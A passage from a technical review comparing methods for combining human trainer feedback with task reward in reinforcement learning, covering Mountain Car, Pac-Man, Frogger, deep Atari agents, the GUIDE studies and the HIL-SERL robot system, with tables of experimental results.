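Yu and colleagues tested the agent in a small version of Pac-Man over 30,000 episodes and in cart-pole over 2,000, first with simulated trainers and then with ten volunteers. In Pac-Man, the agent learned faster than with any single method when a simulated trainer labelled a tenth of the steps and was right 80 per cent of the time. It also did best with the volunteers in that game, choosing action biasing far more often than the other methods for most of training. In cart-pole with volunteers, each single method was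 only slightly better than plain Q-learning, and the agent chose all four about equally often on average, though the average would look the same if each run had settled on a different method.

The agent can choose well only if at least one of its methods is good. When a simulated cart-pole trainer gave random advice at every step, control sharing failed to converge and the other three methods did far worse than plain Q-learning. Yu and colleagues therefore also tried adding plain Q-learning as an option. At episode 200 they made all the human-guided methods give wrong guidance, and the agent adapted. With plain Q-learning available, a trainer who keeps giving wrong advice can lose nearly all influence, because one extra point in a method's score makes the agent about 148 times as likely to choose it.

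This protection has two limits. The agent chooses one method for a whole episode, so it can't follow a trainer in one part of the task and ignore the same trainer in another. The methods also update a shared Q-function, so praise learned through reward addition in one episode can affect the values that action biasing uses in the next, and the agent has to unlearn it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *M3HF*, judge individual pieces of advice by the task's return. Three simulated cooks learn to prepare and deliver a salad together, and a person comments on recordings of their play up to five times. A language model turns each comment into an extra reward function, such as one that rewards the red cook for being close to the onion. If the cooks then do better on the original task, the program raises the newest function's weight by a fixed amount. Otherwise it lowers that weight, but never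 below zero. The program also reduces the weights of older functions as it adds new ones.

In one kitchen, the average return was 102.7 with these weight adjustments and 68.7 without them. Wang and colleagues also prove that any sequence of bad comments can reduce the agents' performance on the original task by at most a limited total amount, assuming that learning converges and that the program measures performance accurately. This holds even if the human weights never reach zero. A trainer who is always wrong can still do some harm, because each new comment affects the agents before the program can measure the results.

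The rule can also give weight to useless comments. Agents usually improve with practice, so a comment may gain weight just because it came before an improvement that would have happened anyway. To test bad advice, Wang and colleagues repeatedly told the program that the cooks had succeeded and had nothing to improve. These cooks performed only slightly worse than cooks trained by the same algorithm without feedback. This suggests that empty praise does little harm, but a specific instruction to do the wrong thing would be a harder test.

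### Using uncertainty to decide when to listen

All these rules need some history of the trainer's advice. A program can instead ask the trainer for feedback only where the agent is unsure. Erskine and colleagues, who also estimate each trainer's consistency, ask for labels on only the most uncertain actions after an episode. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, their agent kept a virtual adult's blood sugar in the target range 60.6 per cent of the time without feedback, 80.4 per cent with labels on randomly chosen actions, and 88.6 per cent with labels on uncertain actions. In a taxi game with many good routes, choosing the uncertain actions made almost no difference. An agent may be unsure there because several actions are equally good.

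*Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026) applies the idea each time the agent chooses an action, using a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, as the teacher. The program measures the entropy of the agent's policy, which is 0 when the agent is certain and 1 when all actions are equally likely. The teacher acts when the entropy is above a fixed threshold, and the agent acts when it is below. With two actions and a threshold of 0.5, the agent acts if its probabilities are 90 and 10 per cent (entropy 0.47), and the teacher acts if they are 70 and 30 per cent (entropy 0.88).

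The teacher's control therefore ends state by state, as the agent becomes confident. But the agent also learns by imitating the teacher's actions, so it may become confident in a mistake it has copied. The teacher can then no longer influence the agent in that state, and the mistake remains until the agent tries another action and learns from the task's reward.

Using the adviser's confidence instead of the agent's removes even this way out. *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weights a language model's probabilities by 1 − H and the agent's by H, where H is the scaled entropy of the language model's advice. If an adviser is 95 per cent sure of "back" and H runs from 0 to 1, H is about 0.29. An agent that is certain of "finish" still goes back on 68 per cent of its visits, however much it learns. *Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for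 LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses guidance designed to become negligible once the agent's policy is better than the advice.

Some recent work still sets the weight by hand. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) adds feedback decoded from brain signals at a fixed weight and reports the best results at 0.7. It suggests that future agents could start with a low weight and increase it as they learn. If the task's reward defines success, human influence would then be strongest at the end of training, when the agent needs it least. A rising weight makes more sense if the designer wants the person's preferences to help define the goal.

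## What head-to-head experiments found

The rules for raising and lowering the trainer's weight all build on a few basic ways of combining the two signals. Several research groups have compared these basic methods on the same task, with the same trainer, to see which helps most.

### Eight methods in Mountain Car

The broadest comparison is Knox and Stone's from 2010. Nineteen people had each trained a Mountain Car agent through feedback alone, and the researchers kept the best of the resulting human-reward models and one of roughly average quality. They combined each model with Sarsa(λ) in eight ways and ran every combination at least 30 times, for 500 episodes per run.

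Earlier sections described six of the eight methods. Of the other two, one adds Ĥ as an input to the agent's value formula, and the other adds an action that means "do what the model recommends", with its own starting Q-value.

A method succeeded if it beat both Sarsa(λ) alone and an agent that simply followed Ĥ, either on average reward over all 500 episodes or on average reward over the last 100. The table compares the combinations with Sarsa(λ) alone. Q-values started at about −120 for the combined agents and at 0 for Sarsa(λ) alone, the values that worked best for each.

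| Method | Reward over all 500 episodes | Reward over the last 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Highest of all, with both models | Higher, about equal best |
| Control sharing | Second highest | Higher |
| Reward addition | Higher | Higher |
| Q augmentation | Higher | Higher |
| Q-values first trained to match Ĥ | Not consistently higher | Higher |
| Potential based on the maximum of Ĥ | Little changed | Higher, but only marginally with one model |
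| Extra action | Much lower with the typical model, higher with the best | No improvement |
| Ĥ as an extra input | Lower with both models | No improvement |

Three of the four weakest methods alter the learner's value function or its inputs before learning starts. Knox and Stone suspect that these changes made Sarsa(λ)'s settings unsuitable, since they had chosen the settings for the original version and did not adjust them. Another problem with the extra input is that a single update to its weight changes the agent's values in every state, so what the agent learns on one hillside disturbs what it knows about the other.

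With the typical model, several methods beat both the model and Sarsa(λ) on both measures. With the best model, only action biasing and control sharing earned more over the whole run than the model alone. A fixed model performs equally well throughout the run, so a learning agent can overtake it only if its later gains exceed its early losses. For example, a combined agent that ends up 5 steps per episode faster than the model saves at most 2,500 steps over 500 episodes. Ten early episodes that each take 250 steps more than the model would cancel that saving.

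Control sharing avoids most of that early loss because the human-reward model's share of the choices starts at 1, so the model selects every action in the first episode. Action biasing with a large weight produces nearly the same behaviour. With reward addition, praise does not affect behaviour until the agent has learned values from it.

Q augmentation uses Ĥ from the first step, but its weight is harder to choose. A weight of 100 can raise a recommended action's value from −120 to −20, which is far too optimistic for this task and causes the same problem as optimistic starting values. A small weight avoids this but gives less guidance.

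Knox and Stone tested whether longer training would let Sarsa(λ) match the combined methods by running it ten times for 1,000 episodes each. Its reward over the last 100 episodes averaged −102.8 when its values were initialized at 0 and −98.8 when they were initialized at −120. Almost all the combinations that had outperformed it after 500 episodes were still better than Sarsa(λ) after 1,000.

### Two tasks and a range of weights

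For each method that needed a weight or a constant, the 2010 experiment tried four to six values and reported the one with the highest total reward. A designer with a new task can't choose a value this way without running the whole experiment first, so in 2012 Knox and Stone retested the four most successful methods over a range of β, in Mountain Car and in cart-pole. The Mountain Car models came from the original training records, and one of the authors trained the cart-pole model.

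A full success now meant beating both Sarsa(λ) and the model alone, over the whole run and at its end. At each method's best β, the results were:

| Method | Mountain Car | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Full success | Full success |
| Control sharing | Full success | Full success |
| Q augmentation | Beat Sarsa(λ) on both measures, but the model only at the end | Full success, with significantly less reward than the two methods above |
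| Reward addition | Beat Sarsa(λ) on both measures, but the model only at the end | No significant change from Sarsa(λ) |

The cart-pole result for reward addition is worse than "no significant change" suggests, because it means none of the tested weights helped noticeably. The method turns into plain Sarsa(λ) as β approaches zero, so picking the best β afterwards can hardly give a result below Sarsa(λ).

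Reward addition can still help in cart-pole. In Harutyunyan and colleagues' experiment, adding programmed advice to the reward helped the agent.

Knox and Stone also compared the methods across the rest of the β range, by how each did at its worst β, how wide a range of β helped, and whether any one value worked in both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing did best, with no clear winner between them. Q augmentation was next and reward addition last, the same order as at the best β.

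The researchers concluded from this ranking that methods do better the more directly they affect the choice of action, and worse the more they affect the value update. Q augmentation affects both and falls in between.

The rule fits all the results, but it rests on only four methods. The most informative comparison is between action biasing and Q augmentation, which use the same sum to choose actions but differ in whether Ĥ also enters the update. However, the weight for action biasing faded after every episode, while the weight for Q augmentation stayed constant, so some of the gap between their results may come from the fading.

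### What happens after the trainer leaves

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car* (Knox, Setapen and Stone, 2011) shows more clearly what goes wrong when praise enters the update. It compared action biasing with reward addition while a person was still training the agent. Two of the authors served as trainers. In each session, the trainer began after 0, 20 or 60 episodes of unaided learning and stopped ten episodes later, and the agent then continued alone up to episode 500. They ran ten sessions for each combination of trainer, method and starting time, or 120 in total.

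Action biasing beat Sarsa(λ) at all three starting times, both over the whole run and in the last 100 episodes. Its margin was smallest when training began at episode 60. The trained agents had slightly easier starting positions, and after a correction for this, the confidence intervals for the episode-60 group and the best version of Sarsa(λ) overlapped a little.

Reward addition also helped while the trainer was present. But performance collapsed within 50 episodes of the trainer's departure and took about 100 episodes to recover. Over the whole run, agents trained this way did worse than Sarsa(λ) alone, though not always significantly.

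Knox and colleagues explain the delay by splitting the learned value into two parts, one for future task reward and one for future praise. Just after training, the agent has learned mainly which actions earn praise immediately. As learning continues, the value of that praise spreads back to earlier states, and the agent starts choosing actions that lead to praise later.

The size of the weight fits this explanation. It could start as high as 10 and fell to about a tenth of its initial value over 100 episodes. At a weight of 10, any predicted rating above 0.1 outweighs the −1 reward for each step, so the car can gain reward by staying on the hills. Once the weight has fallen to 1, the predicted rating must be above 1 to outweigh that penalty.

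The split also shows that the two methods differ only in how heavily the agent discounts future praise. In reward addition, the agent discounts it at the same rate as task reward, while in action biasing the agent ignores it and counts only the rating of the current action. Intermediate discount factors are also possible. In the A–B task, with the careless trainer and β = 3, one extra lap is worth 8.1 in task reward plus 3 times the discount factor for praise, so it becomes better than finishing when that factor exceeds about 0.63.

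Bahrpeyma describes the main theoretical contribution of this research as the recognition that human feedback is not a task reward. The collapse in Mountain Car is some of the best experimental evidence for this, because it came when the praise had started to work like a task reward.

These sessions also happened to include some flawed human-reward models. An agent following one of these models alone would have driven the car back and forth forever from certain starting positions. The table shows the combined agents' average reward per episode, grouped by whether their model had this flaw.

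| Method and kind of model | Training from episode 0 | From episode 20 | From episode 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action biasing, model always reaches the goal | −98 | −102 | −104 |
| Action biasing, model sometimes loops forever | −99 | −103 | −103 |
| Reward addition, model always reaches the goal | −138 | −141 | −131 |
| Reward addition, model sometimes loops forever | −137 | −162 | −135 |

With action biasing, the flaw lengthened each episode by at most one step. Only a few sessions produced models with this flaw, and those models were good in most states, so this is evidence about partly flawed models from expert trainers.

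### Advise against three rivals

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise, which multiplies two policies, with action biasing, control sharing and reward addition. All four methods used Bayesian Q-learning and the same simulated trainer, in the small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger described earlier. The scores below measure total reward over 300 episodes, averaged over 500 runs. A score of 0 means no improvement on Bayesian Q-learning without a trainer, and 1 would be the highest total reward possible in the game.

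| Labels from the trainer | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Reward addition | Control sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, all correct (L = 1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| One action in ten, all correct (L = 0.1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Every action, 55 per cent correct (L = 1, C = 0.55) | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.47 | −2.87 |
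| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.32 |
| Half the actions, 80 per cent correct (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.18 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The paper's own table contains a misprint. Its "Reduced Consistency" column gives L = 0.1 and C = 1.0, and its "Reduced Frequency" column gives L = 1.0 and C = 0.55. The paper's text and learning curves have these values the other way round, as does the table above. The text also cites control sharing's −2.87 as its most extreme example of harm from inconsistent labels, which confirms that the headings are right and the values are swapped. A shorter version of the paper by Griffith and colleagues contains the same mistake.

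Advise scored highest in six of the eight experiments. Its own scores were highest when every action received a correct label, because the program can then treat a single label as conclusive. With 55 per cent of labels correct, Advise did about as well as an agent without a trainer, while all three rival methods did worse than that agent in Pac-Man.

Action biasing clearly performed best in one case, Pac-Man with moderately good labels. Griffith and colleagues suggest that the labels were frequent enough that relying heavily on the trainer gave the agent an extra push towards the goal. With labels of the same quality, Advise learned faster when it assumed that they were always correct, so trusting this trainer more seems to have helped.

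Reward addition led to the loops discussed earlier. In Frogger, a reward of more than 1 per label could make the agent loop forever when labels were rare or sometimes wrong, so the researchers had to use 1, a tiny amount in a game that gives 500 for crossing the road. In Pac-Man they could use 100, because the agent shuttled between two squares only until the ghost arrived and chased it away.

The comparison favoured Advise in one respect. Griffith and colleagues gave Advise the correct value of C in every case, but they tuned the rivals for perfect labels and kept those settings in the other three cases. When only 55 per cent of labels were correct, the value of C given to Advise in effect marked them as nearly worthless. The researchers point out that they could not have used C to set the rivals' parameters. Being able to use C is an advantage of Advise, but only if the designer knows its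 value.

### Changing the reward and the size of the game

Griffith and colleagues tested how much tuning mattered in action biasing by varying the number of points each label was worth. In Pac-Man, 1,000 points per label led to faster learning than no trainer when 80 per cent of labels were correct. When only 55 per cent were correct, the same value made learning much slower, and the best value was 0. Small differences in label quality mattered less. With moderately good labels, 100, 500 and 1,000 points could all give good results in both games.

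Another experiment used the same settings on a larger version of Frogger, with a 6 × 6 grid and four cars. The simulated trainer labelled half the actions with 80 per cent accuracy, in 33,360 different states. Over 50,000 episodes, Advise still learned faster than the agent without a trainer, while the other three methods made almost no difference.

The labels' influence on the three other methods probably faded before the agent could use it. In this version of those methods, each label raises the trainer's weight for that state and action by 1, and every later time step without a label lowers it by 0.001. The effect of one label is gone after 1,000 such steps, and in a game with tens of thousands of states the agent may take much longer to return to the same state. Advise keeps its labels permanently. The researchers say the other methods would need slower fading and a higher weight to do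 as well as they had in the small game. The experiment therefore shows that Advise needs less retuning, but it doesn't show whether Advise would beat the other methods if they were tuned for the larger grid.

### Why the rankings disagree

Control sharing came second of eight in Mountain Car and last of four in Pac-Man and Frogger, partly because the two experiments tested different algorithms under the same name. Knox and Stone's version reduces the trainer's share of control after every episode and uses a model that generalises from all the feedback. In Griffith and colleagues' version, a single label gives the trainer full control. Ten labels for an action raise the weight to 10, which keeps the trainer's share at 100 per cent for 9,000 steps even without another label. When the labels are little better than random, the agent still follows them most of the time.

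In Yu and colleagues' Pac-Man experiments with ten volunteers, action biasing and control sharing did better than reward addition and Q augmentation, as Knox and Stone would predict. In their cart-pole experiments with an unreliable simulated trainer, reward addition and Q augmentation did better. When the trainer was right 51 per cent of the time, reward addition even did slightly better than plain Q-learning.

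This reversal probably depends on how their program used the signals, since it had no model of the trainer. At each step, the trainer's current signal gave the recommended action +10 and the other action −10. Under action biasing, this difference of 20 usually determines the choice, so the agent makes a mistake almost every time the trainer does. Reward addition stores the signals in the agent's values, where they average out over many visits. With a trainer who is right 51% of the time, the right action gains an average of 0.51 × 10 − 0.49 × 10 = 0.2 per visit and the wrong one loses as much, which slightly favors the right action. A human-reward model would average the signals before action biasing used them, so the result is at least as much evidence against acting on raw signals as against action biasing.

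When Yu and colleagues raised the size of the signal from 10 to 100, even a few errors by the trainer greatly impaired both reward addition and Q augmentation.

The frequency of feedback matters too. A reviewer of Griffith and colleagues' paper had asked for tests in which the trainer labels fewer than one action in a hundred, which is closer to what a person can manage. When the trainer labelled one action in a hundred and 80 per cent of the labels were correct, Yu and colleagues found only minor differences between the methods in Pac-Man. In cart-pole, all four methods learned faster than Q-learning and performed about equally well.

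### How tuning can decide the winner

All these comparisons depend on the chosen settings, and one experiment measured how much those settings can matter. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz trained a simulated two-jointed arm to reach a target. They compared a version of Advise for neural networks with DQN-TAMER, a method related to action biasing that weighs Q-values against predicted feedback when choosing an action. The trainer was simulated, and the Advise version always received the true value of C.

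They first reported each method's results with the best of ten settings. They then reported its average over 100 random settings, because a designer who depends on human feedback can rarely search for good settings. The table shows their totals as percentage differences from the same learner without a trainer.

| Correct labels | Advise version, best setting | DQN-TAMER, best setting | Advise version, average setting | DQN-TAMER, average setting |
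|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | +35 | +25 | +16 | +5 |
| 75 per cent | +15 | +1 | +4 | +1 |
| 60 per cent | +6 | +11 | −2 | −6 |

In the last row, DQN-TAMER at its best setting does significantly better than no trainer, but at its average setting it does significantly worse. The two methods also switch order between the two settings, though neither difference between them is significant. Even with perfect labels, tuning accounts for more than half of each method's gain.

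Knox and Stone's 2010 results and the main results of their 2012 experiments compare methods at their best settings. Their analysis across different values of β partly addresses the problem with such comparisons, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. In Griffith and colleagues' experiments, the competing methods had the best setting for perfect labels but a poorly matched one for imperfect labels.

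The small number of trainers also limits these results. The 2010 results come from two people's feedback, the 2012 cart-pole results from one author's, and the 120 sessions from two authors'. Running an experiment 30 or 500 times reduces the noise from the agent's random choices but doesn't show how a different trainer would have done. Yu and colleagues' ten volunteers are the largest human sample in any of these method comparisons.

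The tasks are also small, and one NeurIPS reviewer thought Griffith and colleagues' benchmarks seemed too easy. The experiments used different learners: Sarsa(λ) with a linear formula, Bayesian Q-learning, ordinary Q-learning and a neural network. A method that suits one may not suit another. For example, Advise relies on the learner's estimate of its uncertainty, which Sarsa(λ) does not provide. None of these experiments tested Advise on Knox and Stone's tasks with their human-reward models, so the two sets of results can't be merged into one ranking.

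When a person gave the feedback, action biasing did at least as well as reward addition in every comparison, and usually better. It did worse only with simulated trainers whose signals were very unreliable.

### Faster learning and the task's optimum

Total reward over a run mostly measures how fast an agent learns, and an agent can learn quickly without finding the best policy. Suppose one agent earns nothing for 20 episodes and then 480 points per episode, while another earns nothing for 100 episodes and then 500 per episode. After 300 episodes, the first is ahead by 134,400 points to 100,000, although its final policy is worse. The second needs another 1,720 episodes to catch up. Griffith and colleagues' scores cover only the first 300 episodes, so they could not show such a difference. Cederborg and colleagues measured only learning speed too.

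Knox and Stone measured performance at the end of the run, but by then most of the trainer's influence had faded in action biasing, control sharing and reward addition. These methods multiplied their weight by 0.98 after each episode, so by episode 400 it had fallen to 0.03 per cent of its starting value. For these methods, the last 100 episodes therefore show how well the agent does after the trainer's influence has faded, but not whether it would have been safe to leave that influence in place. Only Q augmentation kept its full weight to the end.

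Sarsa(λ) alone had not reached the optimum even after 1,000 episodes, since other agents had better final scores. Human guidance improved the final result in this task, but a trainer who was wrong about part of the task could make it worse, even after the trainer had gone.

A direct test would need a task with a known best policy, a trainer who is wrong in the same way every time, and enough further training to show whether the agent recovers. Behboudian and colleagues' experiment on a 2 × 2 grid meets these conditions but used a program as the adviser. Among experiments with human trainers, the closest is the one with Mountain Car agents whose models sometimes looped forever. But the trainers had not meant to produce those models, and nobody knew exactly how far the agents' final policies were from the best one.

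## Deep networks, robots and language models

Most of those comparisons used small tasks in which the agent could represent its values with a table or a simple formula. A robot with a camera almost never receives the same image twice, so a table would not help. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to estimate action values from images, and often a second network to predict the trainer's feedback. The deep Q-network (DQN), a standard example, runs Q-learning with a neural network trained on random samples from a replay buffer.

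### What networks and replay change

Q-learning is guaranteed to converge only if the agent tries every action in every state, which is impossible when there are too many states to visit. A deep network estimates the value of an untried action by generalising from similar cases. If a trainer keeps the agent on one route, its estimates for everything off that route are largely guesses. Bahrpeyma's review found that theory gives little guidance on how a changing shaping signal interacts with networks and experience replay.

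Replay affects the combination methods differently, depending on whether the human signal is part of what the buffer stores.

| Method | Reward the agent learns from when it replays a step | Effect of a change in the trainer's feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing, control sharing, multiplied policies | Task reward only | None on the stored steps |
| Reward addition, sum stored | Task reward plus the old praise | The agent keeps learning from outdated praise |
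| Reward addition, praise recomputed | Task reward plus the current prediction | The correct Q-values change |
| Potential-based shaping | Task reward plus a difference of two potentials | Both potentials must come from matching versions |

In the last row, the program can store both potentials with each step, so the bonuses still cancel along the path the agent took. But Bahrpeyma points out that the network still has no stable target. A training sample mixes steps from many versions of the potential, so the network's estimates have to follow a moving average of them. Updating the potential less often reduces the problem, though the review found no controlled study comparing ways to store bonuses.

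Deep learning programs also tend to rescale rewards. DQN agents for Atari games usually clip them, so that any positive reward counts as 1. Rescaling can change the balance between the task's reward and the trainer's even if β stays the same. In the A–B task, clipping the reward for finishing from 10 to 1 lowers the careless trainer's threshold for endless looping from 2.11 to 0.21. With both clipping and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.02.

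### The first deep versions

*FRESH* (Xiao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) applied reward addition to two Atari games, Bowling and Skiing. Both are hard for DQN agents because the reward comes late. In Skiing, for example, the player learns only at the end of the game how many gates they passed.

A person watched recordings from the agent's replay buffer, in a program that could slow them down, and labelled actions and states as good or bad. Labelling began with 500 labels in Bowling and 5,000 in Skiing and continued during training. A feedback network learned to predict these labels. It had ten outputs for actions and ten for states, each trained on a different random part of the data. When the ten outputs roughly agreed, the program treated the prediction as confident. The agent then earned fixed bonuses on top of the clipped task reward: 0.2 for taking the predicted best action and 0.1 for reaching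 a state predicted to be good.

The confidence test for actions was weaker than its name suggests. As printed, the formula measures the spread in the actions' positions on a list. If five outputs favour action 1 and five favour action 2, the spread is about 0.5 and the prediction passes. If they split evenly between actions 1 and 4, the outputs disagree just as much, but the spread is about 1.6 and the prediction fails. At the best setting, about 97 per cent of the action predictions passed the test.

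In Bowling, FRESH agents trained using a network with a single output for each kind of label scored below a human expert on average and varied widely between runs. With ten outputs, the agent scored 187 over five runs, 21 per cent more than the expert, while the best published result for a version of DQN was 70.5. But Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER that ignores task reward, had already scored about 180, so feedback alone could achieve nearly the same result. The task reward mattered more in Skiing, where FRESH matched the expert's score of −4,400 and beat a policy that only followed its feedback network.

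Early in training, the agent could also get stuck collecting praise, the usual problem with reward addition. The researchers added a penalty whenever the screen hardly changed between steps. This stops an agent from collecting praise while standing still, but an agent moving back and forth between two places would not trigger it. For future work, they suggested turning the network's output into a potential.

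Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) had already built a deep version of action biasing in *DQN-TAMER*. One network learns Q-values from task reward, another learns Ĥ from feedback, and the agent takes the action with the highest weighted sum. The weight on Ĥ starts at 1 and decays by a factor of 0.9999 at every step, so it falls to 0.37 after 10,000 steps. It keeps falling even if the agent is stuck in an endless episode, whereas the older schedule lowered the weight only when an episode ended.

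The main tests used a simulated trainer in an 8 × 8 maze and a small taxi game, with 30 runs per condition. The trainer praised any move that reduced the number of squares to the current goal and criticised the others. In the maze, reward addition beat a plain DQN when feedback was immediate but lost its advantage when most feedback arrived a step or two late. DQN-TAMER was less affected by the delay. It spread each signal over the last few steps, while reward addition seems to have credited the signal to the agent's latest action, so part of the difference comes from how the methods handled delay. When the trainer left after 30 episodes, DQN-TAMER kept improving from task reward, while Deep TAMER stagnated.

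This trainer's feedback was unusually safe to add to the environment reward. A step towards the goal earned +1 and a step back earned −1, so the feedback around a loop summed to zero. Apart from moves into walls and the effect of discounting, the feedback was a difference in potential, where the potential was the negative of the distance to the goal. A generous person's feedback would not cancel out in this way. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) similarly warns that distance-based feedback may not represent human feedback, which leans positive and changes with the agent's behaviour.

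Arakawa and colleagues included a person in a demonstration with a small robot car in a real maze. A program used a camera to read the person's face, and counted a happy expression as praise and expressions such as anger or sadness as criticism. The car learned the maze even though the program misread about 15 per cent of expressions, but the demonstration included no car without a trainer for comparison.

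Deep Policy Shaping, the version of Advise that Wei and colleagues tested on a simulated arm, multiplies the agent's policy by one that a feedback network predicts. The original Advise counts labels for each state and action, which doesn't work when states rarely repeat. The network instead predicts the probability that each action is right, and its training accounts for the consistency C.

A network trained this way becomes far too certain if it memorises individual labels. For a single "right" label with C = 0.8, Advise would put the probability at 80 per cent, but the network's error is lowest when it predicts 100 per cent. Wei and colleagues limit this overconfidence by keeping each prediction within a band around 50 per cent that narrows over time. With the fastest schedule they considered, the band after 100,000 steps runs from 47.5 to 52.5 per cent, so the feedback can change the odds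 between two actions by at most about 11 per cent.

The arm received simulated labels on every tenth step for the first 10,000 steps. Any wrong labels were random errors, so the experiment does not show how well the narrowing band would limit the influence of a trainer who makes the same mistake every time.

### Fifty people and a learned stand-in

Despite its record in the earlier experiments, reward addition remains in use because it works with almost any learning algorithm. This is particularly useful when actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, because the program cannot list every action and compare their values of Q + βĤ.

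In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), 50 adults with no training in the tasks or algorithms rated an agent continuously, from −1 to 1, by moving a mouse pointer over a scale. Each person did this for up to ten minutes per task. The program shifted the ratings back by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time and added them to the task reward with no weight or decay. Meanwhile, a network learned to predict the person's ratings, and it then replaced the person for another ten minutes of training.

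The agents learned from images in three tasks: a bowling game, a search for treasure in a maze and a game of hide-and-seek. In the treasure and hide-and-seek tasks, agents with human feedback reached success rates up to 30 percentage points higher than the same algorithm without it, and could match that algorithm's performance in half the time. They also did much better than a version of Deep TAMER adapted to continuous actions. In bowling, all the methods performed about equally well. The results show that human feedback helped, but not that addition was the best way to use it, because the experiment did not include action biasing or control sharing.

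One benefit was faster exploration. After two minutes of feedback, the treasure-hunting agents were uncovering more of the maze than unguided agents, though the unguided agents later caught up.

The reward scales help explain why these agents did not end up circling for praise. In both maze tasks, the agent lost 1 point per step and gained 10 for success. The highest possible rating was 1, so a fully praised step earned a total of 0. Circling forever could therefore never earn a positive total, whereas a fully praised route to the goal always did. Ratings could still change which route was best. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, a 10-step route with neutral ratings is worth about −0.4, slightly less than the 0 from endless circling with full praise, while a 50-step route with full praise is worth about 6.1. A person who liked watching the agent explore could therefore have taught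 it to take a detour, and the learned stand-in would have kept rewarding it.

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) reanalysed the ratings from the same 50 people and found that nearly identical behaviour could receive very different ratings at different times. They suggest that people praised exploration early on and later expected the agent to head for the goal. A network trained to predict the ratings has to average these two standards, even though the earlier one no longer applies.

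Their method changes only what happens after the person leaves. It uses the ratings to decide which of two pieces of behaviour the person preferred:

1. The program takes ten consecutive ratings, covering about five seconds, and compares every pair. This gives 45 comparisons.
2. If two ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale, it records a tie.
3. A network learns a reward for each piece of behaviour so that the one with the higher reward is more likely to be the preferred one. If the rewards are 1 and 0, for example, the predicted chance is 73 per cent.

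Slow changes in a person's standards have little effect on these comparisons, because both ratings come from the same few seconds. In a second version, the networks for all 50 people vote on each pair, and a final network learns from the share of votes.

Ji and Chen continued training the agents saved at the end of each person's session, for 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the other tasks. The results depended on whose feedback they used.

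| Source of the learned reward | 15 people with the highest cognitive test scores | All 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| One person's comparisons | Better than GUIDE in all three tasks | Slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt |
| Votes from all 50 networks | Best in all three tasks | Best in all three tasks |

In the two maze tasks, voting beat a reward designed by experts that the GUIDE study had treated as an approximate upper limit, without giving more weight to the people with the best test scores. But few designers have 50 trainers for one agent, and voting cannot correct a mistake that most of them share. A designer with a single trainer would have to use the first version, which fell behind GUIDE in one task when the researchers included everyone.

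Comparisons also create a new problem for reward addition, because they determine the differences between rewards but not their overall level. Adding 5 to every reward changes none of the predicted preferences. In the maze tasks, however, an extra 5 per step would turn the penalty of 1 into a reward of 4 and give the agent a reason to avoid finishing. A trainer who praises every action creates the same problem. The program therefore needs a separate rule to set the level, for example by centring the predictions on zero.

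### Taking over the controls

A person training a real robot can take control when something goes wrong. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system built around this idea. An operator watches a robot arm practise and, when it gets stuck or heads for failure, steers it with a 3D mouse for a few steps. This is a form of control sharing in which the person decides when to step in. The operator does so often at first, then less as the robot improves.

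The operator's judgement does not enter the reward. A network looks at the camera images and gives 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for unnecessary gripper movements in some tasks. The program updates Q(s,a) towards

r + γ × (average Q(s′,a′) over the robot's own policy).

HIL-SERL takes the next action a′ from the robot's policy, even if the operator is about to choose a different one. Langlois and Everitt's modified Sarsa does the same to keep a supervisor's interference out of the learned values. If HIL-SERL stored its values in a table and explored enough, they would therefore not depend on the operator's skill.

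The human data strongly influences what the network learns because a network best fits the cases that appear most often in its training. The robot starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations in one buffer, and the program draws half of every training batch from that buffer. The program adds the robot's own steps only to a second buffer, but it adds the operator's corrections to both. Even if the operator controls 5 per cent of the robot's practice, more than half of each batch shows human actions.

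The table gives some of the results. The comparison is with robots that learned by imitation from the same amount of human data.

| Task | Training time (hours) | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt (imitation, then HIL-SERL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3, 4.8 |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 100% | 13.4, 6.7 |
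| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3, 8.8 |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 | 79% | 100% | 16.1, 13.6 |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1, 7.2 |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% | not given |

Across all tasks, the average success rate rose from 49.7 to 100 per cent, and the average time fell from 9.6 to 5.4 seconds. The paper's summary gives a training time of 1 to 2.5 hours, but the timing belt task took 6 hours.

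The gain in speed comes from the task reward. Discounting makes an early success worth more to a robot that learns from reward, whereas an imitating robot copies the operator's pace and hesitations. The Jenga robot learned from 30 demonstrations without live corrections, so its result is evidence for combining human data with task reward, but not for having a person take over the controls. Luo and colleagues report, however, that corrections were crucial in the harder tasks.

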